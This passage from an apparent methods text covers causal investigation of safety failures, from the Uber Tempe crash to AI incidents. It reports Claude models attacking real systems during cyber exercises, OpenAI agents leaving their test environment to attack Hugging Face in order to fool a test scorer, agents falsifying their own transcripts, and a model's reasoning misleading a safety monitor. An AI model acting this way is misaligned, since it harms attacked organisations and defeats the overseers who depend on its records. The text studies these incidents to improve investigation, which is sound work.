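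Other scholars then questioned, in the same journal, how researchers could carry out this kind of analysis and whether the benefits justified the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more positive view of what Bayesian reasoning can do for qualitative research. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, accepts that some researchers will prefer to use the logic informally. He also reports a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway.

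Nobody measured the 0.03, so people can use the same drafts, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach different conclusions. Suppose a colleague thinks the corrected drafts had a 0.10 probability under the rival explanation. Her belief in the review is then 75% instead of 91%. If she keeps the 0.03 but starts with only a 20% belief in the review, she ends at 71%. If she makes both changes, she ends at 43% and still thinks the review probably wasn't the main cause.

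This sensitivity seems a good reason to write the numbers down, because the two colleagues can then see exactly where they disagree. They might then find out how often pharmacists correct a dangerous draft when a model is working well. But a researcher who publishes "91%" without the range makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Methodologists also disagree about how to treat explanations that can both be true. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends Sherry Zaks's broader scheme, in which rival explanations may be compatible or even part of the same explanation. A Bayesian can instead reword the hypotheses so that only one can be true. In one murder example from this debate, two suspects lead to three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam committed the murder. Such rewording is often necessary after an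 accident, when one party blames a careless worker and another blames the employer.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety measure was the person in the driver's seat, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take control in an emergency. Uber changed the software and the working rules before it resumed testing that December, so the details below don't describe automated vehicles today.

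The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video, phone records and interviews. Investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision in unusual detail, partly because sensor readings and speeds are easier to interpret than a language model's reasoning text.

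| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
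| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough, but it didn't predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained operators to deal with them. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version of the software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

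Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the second was up, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

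Removing the delay would probably not have been enough, because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the speeds and limits in the NTSB's report suggests that braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and that the car's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

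Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, slightly above the 43 mph that the NTSB gives as the pedestrian system's upper limit. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a more reassuring physical test. It drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

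### The operator or the arrangement?

One explanation of the crash is that the operator failed, and another is that Uber's arrangement made failure likely. Both could be true, so they need to be worded more precisely. The first can mean that few people doing the same job would have lapsed as she did. The second can mean that such lapses were common under Uber's arrangement and that she happened to be the one in the car that night.

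Both explanations can be true only if the operator wasn't watching the road, so they face the same hoop test, and both pass it easily. An account belonging to her was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera inside the car shows that she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

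The operator instead told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report unusual events. If so, a task Uber had given her would have drawn her eyes from the road. But the tablet's data show no interaction during the last 19 minutes of the trip and nothing on the screen that called for a response, so this third explanation fails its hoop test.

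Both explanations also assume that an attentive operator could have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. In a test at the site, a police officer could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, although he was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which seems about right.

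None of this evidence shows which of the two explanations is correct. A television show on the operator's phone is strong evidence that she was distracted, but both explanations predict that. To learn whether her lapse was unusual, investigators need to know what other operators did.

Uber had some evidence about this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from the cameras inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those 18 could be nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them, because Uber seldom checked the videos, usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, and recorded only the checks that found one. Still, finding 18 with so few checks is more probable if phone use was common than if it was not. If it is three times as probable (an invented figure), belief in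 the second explanation rises from 50% to 75%.

The timing of the television show favors the first explanation. The NTSB regards the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely goes wrong. Research in aviation and other fields finds that people monitor such machines poorly, and do so even less well as failures become rarer. But the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so it can't have been a response to how smoothly the car drove that night. She may have become complacent earlier, since she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. If the timing is 1.6 times as probable under the first explanation (this number is also invented), belief in the second falls back to 65%.

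Better evidence was probably available, because the cars had cameras facing their operators and someone could have reviewed a random sample of trips. Phone use in 30 of 100 trips would have clearly shown that the arrangement was at fault, while phone use in only one would have suggested an unusual lapse.

There is much stronger evidence that Uber's arrangement did little to catch a lapse once it happened. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. A second person might have seen the pedestrian or discouraged the operator from watching television. Supervisors could have stopped her earlier if they had reviewed the videos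 of her, but investigators found no sign that anyone had. Uber had also rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The changes Uber made afterward show that some of these gaps were avoidable. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds, and changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These and other changes took nine months of work, so leaving Volvo's system on in March would not have been simple.

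A combination of the two explanations best fits the evidence. The operator chose to watch television, and the arrangement provided almost nothing else to protect the pedestrian. It is less certain that the arrangement also made that choice likely. This was a failure of use within a weak design, in the terms used earlier for how a safety measure can fail.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Process tracing gives no reason to put the operator first, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if either the operator had been watching or Volvo's automatic braking had been on.

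### Fault trees and CAST

Engineers have other ways to analyse an accident, which can lead to different answers about its cause. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the events that had to occur for it to happen. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes it as one of the early safety engineering methods, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of component failures and human errors.

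A simple tree for Tempe would have the collision at the top. Below it, an "and" gate would join three events that all had to happen: the software didn't brake in time, the operator didn't brake in time, and Volvo's system didn't brake. Below the operator's event, an "or" gate would join two possible causes: she was looking away, or she was watching but reacted too slowly. Analysts stop at events they see no need to break down further, often because they have a failure rate for them.

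A fault tree helps calculate how much protection each layer adds, but the answer depends on how the layers affect one another. Suppose the software mishandles 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000 and the operator is looking away 1% of the time. With Volvo's emergency braking system off, 1 encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. If the operator has come to trust the software and looks away 34% of the time, as the operator in Tempe did, that rises to about 1 in 3,000. Turning the braking system on would reduce it to about 1 in 20,000 if the system prevented 17 out of every 20 collisions. The encounter rates are invented, but they show how a fault tree can badly underestimate the risk if it treats the operator's attention as fixed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise organisations for multiplying low failure probabilities in this way and then ignoring the risk.

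Kroll and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen without any component failing. The Tempe crash is close to an example. The car's system reported no sensor or system failures, and the software was following its design when it waited a second and then did not brake hard. An analyst can put "software didn't brake" into a fault tree, but the tree doesn't explain why a design that relied so heavily on the operator gave her so little warning.

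The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a different approach in the early 2000s. She treats safety as a property of the whole system. People and organisations maintain it by constraining how the system's parts behave. In her method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), the investigator maps who or what controlled each part of the system, what information each controller received, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. CAST defines a cause as a gap in this control, such as a missing constraint, a mistaken belief or feedback that never arrived.

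Applying this to the Tempe crash gives a series of control loops. The software controlled the car, but it relied on the operator in an emergency and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber controlled the operator through its rules, but its supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown whether she followed those rules. Arizona could have controlled Uber, but it didn't require companies to apply for permission to test cars with a person inside. The federal road safety agency asked developers for voluntary safety reports but didn't evaluate the ones it received. At each level, those responsible for safety knew too little about what was happening below them.

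An investigator who uses CAST can therefore continue well past the point where a fault tree would stop. Kroll and colleagues argue that an analysis should cover as much of a system's development, operation and management as is needed to explain how harm could arise, and that an accident may have no single root cause. This is a sensible way to find things worth fixing, but it also makes it easy to collect weaknesses that had no effect on the accident, because most organisations have many and hindsight makes them look important.

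Process tracing is stricter than CAST because it counts a suspected cause only if the evidence supports the steps from it to the outcome better than it supports a rival explanation. The tracing stops when the remaining evidence can't distinguish between the explanations that are left. In the Tempe case, this happens at the question of how common phone use was. The NTSB criticised Uber for carrying out few drug tests on operators and having no policy on managing fatigue, but concluded that neither drugs nor fatigue on the operator's part played a role in the crash. A CAST analysis would include both gaps in its findings as further signs of poor oversight. In process tracing, they fail a hoop test as causes of this death, although Uber still had good reason to fix them because they could contribute to future deaths.

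## What evidence can investigators get from inside an AI system?

In Tempe, investigators could replay the car's sensor data, but they couldn't rerun the events to test whether an earlier alert would have made the operator look up. Investigators can often run a similar test on a language model by restoring the text it was working from at a given moment, changing one line and letting it continue. They can also read what the model wrote as it reasoned, and sometimes search its training data. Whether they can do any of this usually depends on the developer.

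### Which records reveal which causes

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a parent to give a child 50 milligrams of a medicine when the right dose is 5. The action log should contain the parent's question, any leaflets the chatbot looked up, its answer and the time of each step. The chain of thought is the text the model wrote while reasoning, before it answered. The system prompt contains the developer's instructions for every conversation, and the settings include the model's version and how much chance affects its choice of words. Interviews with staff can reveal why they chose those instructions and settings, and the training data may show why the model tends to make such mistakes.

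*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) links records like these to three groups of causes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its users and its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, such as a vague request or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that an observer can see in the output, without assuming that the model has a human-like mind.

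The table condenses their scheme and adds examples from the invented pharmacy.

| Record | Causes it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, change logs, logs of filters and other components | System factors | An update deleted the instruction to ask the patient's age |
| User's question, documents looked up, tool errors | Contextual factors | The leaflet gave only adult doses |
| Chain of thought, answers and actions | All three groups | The model noted the child's age and then used the adult dose |
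| Exact version, settings and access to the model | All three, mainly through reconstruction | The same question produces the same mistake |

One wrong dose can have causes in all three groups, because cognitive errors usually arise from something in the system or its context. The records still help investigators tell these causes apart. If the parent never mentioned a child, the model didn't overlook anything in her question. If she did and the chain of thought never refers to the child, the model probably missed that detail.

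Sometimes one record is nearly enough to explain an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. Anyone with dated copies of the prompt could have checked that explanation.

Outsiders rarely have records of what happened inside an AI system. In 2025, security researchers reported that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's, or correctly identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. Labelling outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but would help less with the second.

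Investigators may also find that records were deleted or never kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. If a doctor took six weeks to connect a child's illness with the chatbot, a 30-day log would be gone by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and extend that period when an incident needs investigation, or from the start where the risk is high.

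### Running the case again

An AI investigator can test a suspected cause by repeatedly running the same model from the same point, with and without that cause, and counting how often the outcome follows. Because she makes the change herself and holds everything else fixed, no hidden difference between the two versions can explain the result. Historians who suspect that a telegram started a war can't rerun events without the telegram, so they have to infer what would have happened from the surviving evidence, using tests like those of process tracing.

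In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks largely to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were. If that belief caused the attacks, clearer evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the saved transcripts and editing the evidence they saw.

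Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when there were clearer signs that the situation was real, but its actions hardly changed. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

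Three incidents that looked alike in July therefore seem to need different remedies. Clearer rules about permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to expect they would have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. But the re-runs don't rule out that belief affected what Mythos 5 did, since unambiguous evidence did stop it. The model may have required far more proof than the situation warranted, which is close to what Anthropic means by its diagnosis of "biased reasoning".

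A model chooses its words partly at random, so investigators need to re-run it many times to estimate how often it attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attacks in 80% of re-runs from the original text and in 60% after the investigator adds a warning. If she runs each version once, there is a 32% chance that the model attacks only without the warning and a 12% chance that it attacks only with it. Otherwise, the two runs will have the same outcome. She needs about 80 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so restarting from a late point takes much less time than restarting from the beginning.

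Even with a precise rate, investigators can't be sure what would have happened on the original occasion. If the warning cut attacks from 80% to 30%, Tian and Pearl's bounds would put the probability that it would have prevented the original attack between 62.5% and 87.5%.

Investigators can also run a safety measure again on the same model behaviour. Anthropic checked its filters and monitors against the incidents. The cyberattack filters it ships with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the filter for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. This is unusually direct evidence about a safety measure, but it shows only where the measure would first have intervened. After being blocked, the model might have found another way, and a filter that a company has revised since an incident may do better on that incident than on the next one.

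### When re-running fails

Withdrawing a dangerous model is prudent, but investigators then can't study it directly, which is the best way to find out why it was dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so METR couldn't run it, and according to OpenAI, neither could its own researchers.

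The surroundings may also be impossible to restore. Over a thousand agents influenced one another in the Hugging Face incident, and restarting one of them would not bring back the rest. Anthropic couldn't rerun its models on the real internet, so it built simulated versions of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. The 30% might therefore include attacks that the models would never make on a real target. The models might equally be using the idea of a simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Investigators can't easily separate these explanations with a simulation, because they would need to vary whether the target is real.

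Training can in principle be re-run too, with some of the data removed or added. Anthropic searched its training records back to the Claude 4 models and found examples of biased reasoning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the training exercises did not directly reward it. Anthropic found no definite cause. When it added more exercises designed to teach good conduct, biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of training. This result supports the remedy but doesn't show what caused the problem.

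### How far to trust the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal planned misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tests before they cheated. In the same study, penalising a model for such thoughts sometimes taught it to hide its misconduct, so an investigator should ask whether the developer trained the model on its chain of thought. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid such training.

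The reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic relied mainly on it but warns that models don't always write down everything that influences them. Anthropic therefore showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding text. The copies were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system. This supports the diagnosis of bias, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies presumably hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model some reason to expect a simulation.

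A damaging statement in a model's chain of thought is usually better evidence than an innocent one. In an invented example, an investigator thinks it equally likely that a model sincerely mistook its target for a simulation or that it would have attacked anyway. She guesses that the model would write "this is only a simulation" 95% of the time if it was sincerely mistaken, and 70% of the time if it would have attacked anyway. If she finds those words, the probability she gives to a sincere mistake rises only from 50% to 58%. But if she finds "this is real, but I'll carry on", and thinks those words 20 times as likely from a model that would have attacked anyway, the probability she gives to that explanation rises from 50% to 95%. Even an admission could be less reliable if the model had drifted into role play.

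Investigators can question the model afterwards, but its answers are more like a new reading of the transcript than a memory of what happened. Mythos 5 answered inconsistently, and it admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the reply. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity while it worked and found weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Neither kind of evidence is strong enough to rely on alone. The edited re-runs are better evidence because they measure what the model did.

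### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Three researchers from two nonprofits, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had a copy of an unauthorised message board on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By the end they also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

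For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Because this method selected on the outcome, the transcripts would be good for reconstructing the attack but poor for learning how common it was to join in, or what the other agents were doing. They might also omit most of the attack. To check for such omissions, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample.

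| Transcripts available | Messages tested | Messages traced |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, picked by signs of intrusion | 15 about the attack, from METR's sample of 100 | 3, or 6 after a closer search by OpenAI |
| The same 285 | About 300 about the attack, from OpenAI's sample of 2,000 | 25% |
| About 1,300, after the broader search | 100 on any subject | 99 |

Three messages out of 15 is compatible with any coverage from about 4% to 48%, so METR's sample could show that a lot was missing but not how much. OpenAI estimated coverage from a larger sample at roughly 20% to 30%, or slightly more after allowing for missed matches. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen only because the agents had used the message board. METR already had some of them.

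METR traced 99 of 100 messages, which implies coverage of at least about 95%. It matched 93 to the exact action and the other six only to an agent. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The test can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels, though METR's scans suggested that those channels carried little of the traffic.

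The pharmacy could draw 100 complaints at random from its telephone records and see how many of the conversations they describe appear in the chatbot's log. This check takes little work and would suit many other investigations.

The broader set changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened, as well as the numbers. They had thought one recurring term referred to a project phase, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. They also learned on that visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their own records.

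### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Investigators could distinguish these motives from the agents' chains of thought, but hardly from their actions alone, since either motive would lead an agent to search Hugging Face's private data.

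METR used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. The AI labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts; many were in both groups. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These results make METR's explanation likelier than simple theft, but it is far from certain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The motive matters because hiding the answers better would do little to deter an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

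The task helps explain both motives. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the way the instructions require, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Ezell and colleagues would call the task a contextual factor. It doesn't explain why so many agents continued after writing that the attack was out of scope. Explaining that would require evidence about their training.

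### Records that the agents had altered

The agents under investigation had changed part of the evidence. A search found falsified actions in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because the search missed at least one known case.

Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test. More skilful tampering might leave no trace, but METR argues that agents would probably have made intermediate attempts first, and it found none. That inference seems reasonable for the transcripts. The message board is less reliable evidence because OpenAI copied it only on 20 July, when agents may already have had the means to edit it. METR found attempts to delete messages but no successful deletions in the transcripts it had, which did not cover the final days.

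The agents did much less to hide their reasoning than to hide their actions. METR isn't sure why, but the agents may have learned that their reasoning was unlikely to be graded. The investigators could read reasoning in which agents discussed, in plain words, how to fake the record. Records that the agents can't alter would be a safer check than relying on the agents to reason openly.

The order of events was uncertain too. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Hugging Face separately reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches when the agents lost access in the transcripts.

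### AI systems as analysts

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each were one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all of them would take more than 30 working years. METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days.

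These analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change with a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

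Anthropic found much the same fault when it tested new safety monitors that read a model's chain of thought and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, with nothing real at stake. An investigator could guard against this by having one analyst judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, much as Deaton and colleagues withheld hospitals' death rates from the people studying those hospitals.

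METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the agents in the attack, and the model might also have lied about what it found. About 5% of those agents ran on the same model. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but doubts that it would have noticed. It would have been useful to have a model from another developer review at least a sample of the same material.

Results also depend on how the investigators word the question. METR's final search found that at least 20% of the agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, with looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50%. When the definition is settled, people can check a random sample by hand and correct the total:

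true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose an AI analyst flags 20% of transcripts, and people checking a sample find that it catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The true share of real cases is then (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. This works only if people can recognise the real cases, and METR found even short passages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

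AI searches can also miss whole groups of records. Anthropic's first search for incidents used AI agents to cover about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. People could not have done either job in the time available, so investigators usually have to rely on an AI analyst and can only choose whether to measure its error rate.

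### Who decides what investigators see

OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test itself contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the role of training and the company's response from the investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credit.

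The Indian Express argues that the result may be incomplete because OpenAI dictated the terms, confined the inquiry to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days of access. The agents' misconduct had gone on for about two months. METR accepts part of this criticism. It says that its dependence on good relations with developers, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, affected its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. But it stands by its substantive findings and says that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

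METR told OpenAI that its transcript data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited METR back and supplied much more. This supports METR on one point, but the objection to the restricted scope is harder to answer. Even complete candour about the agreed questions could not show whether a safeguard should have stopped the attack, or why the models were disposed to join it.

Before its visits, METR published a list of what a proper root-cause investigation needs, which The Decoder summarised. The table compares that list with what METR had at OpenAI.

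| Access a root-cause inquiry needs | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, for example for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
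| Ideally, retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the scope |

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access and publication can vary even with one company. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but the reviewers had only the company's own report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where the assessment is incomplete, but they have to trust METR on the central evidence. In a statement quoted in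 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were, he said, commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

METR's inquiry into the Claude incidents has wider terms than its investigation at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported in September that the inquiry would run for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic had already found transcripts that its first search missed. METR had apparently published no findings from the inquiry by early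 November 2026. Its report on the pace of Anthropic's research came out that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that as a separate project.

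## What can be learned by comparing deployments?

Anthropic restarted its models with one detail changed, but nobody can do that with a pharmacy or a city. Researchers who compare whole deployments have to argue that nothing other than the safety measure explains the difference in harm, and the assumptions they need depend on the design of the comparison.

### Matched pairs

The most-similar selection rule produces a matched pair, such as two pharmacies that differ only in whether a pharmacist reviews flagged answers. In a hypothetical year, 4 customers take a wrong dose at the pharmacy with review and 12 do at the one without it. This comparison uses what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* (Gisselquist, 2014) explains that if an outcome occurs in one case but not in another, and the two share every circumstance except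 one, that circumstance is "the effect, or the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause".

The researcher has to assume that she has found and measured every other feature that matters, which Gisselquist calls a big assumption. Some political scientists doubt that it ever holds for countries, because even carefully chosen ones differ in too many ways. Pharmacies are simpler, but the one with a reviewer may also have a manager who follows up complaints. The difference in errors could also be due to luck. If both pharmacies had the same underlying error rate, 16 wrong doses would still split 12 to 4 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

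Comparing two deployments is better for refuting a claim than for proving one. A pharmacy with no reviewer and hardly any wrong doses would show that review isn't necessary for safety, and one with a reviewer and many wrong doses would show that it isn't sufficient.

Researchers can also compare two cases within one organisation, where more of the background is the same. The best example in AI oversight comes from a software fault.

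### Staff who received wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses government records about the family to score each call for future risk, from 1 to 20. Staff could disregard most scores. But if the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. The staff's judgement was therefore a safety measure against mistakes by the software.

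A fault then caused the software to read some of the records as zeros, so staff saw wrong scores on some calls, though usually only slightly wrong ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. They point out that a trial that deliberately gave staff false scores would have been unethical.

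Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated the two groups at similar rates. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that the software flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and overrode the flag on the other 34%. They overrode 43% of the flags that were mistaken.

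Staff did take some account of the software. Of the calls whose recalculated scores put them in the flagged group, staff investigated 58% before the software arrived and 71% afterwards. The share of all calls investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow.

The evidence that staff corrected wrong scores is stronger for scores that missed danger than for false alarms. Except among the highest scores, staff showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. They also investigated 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

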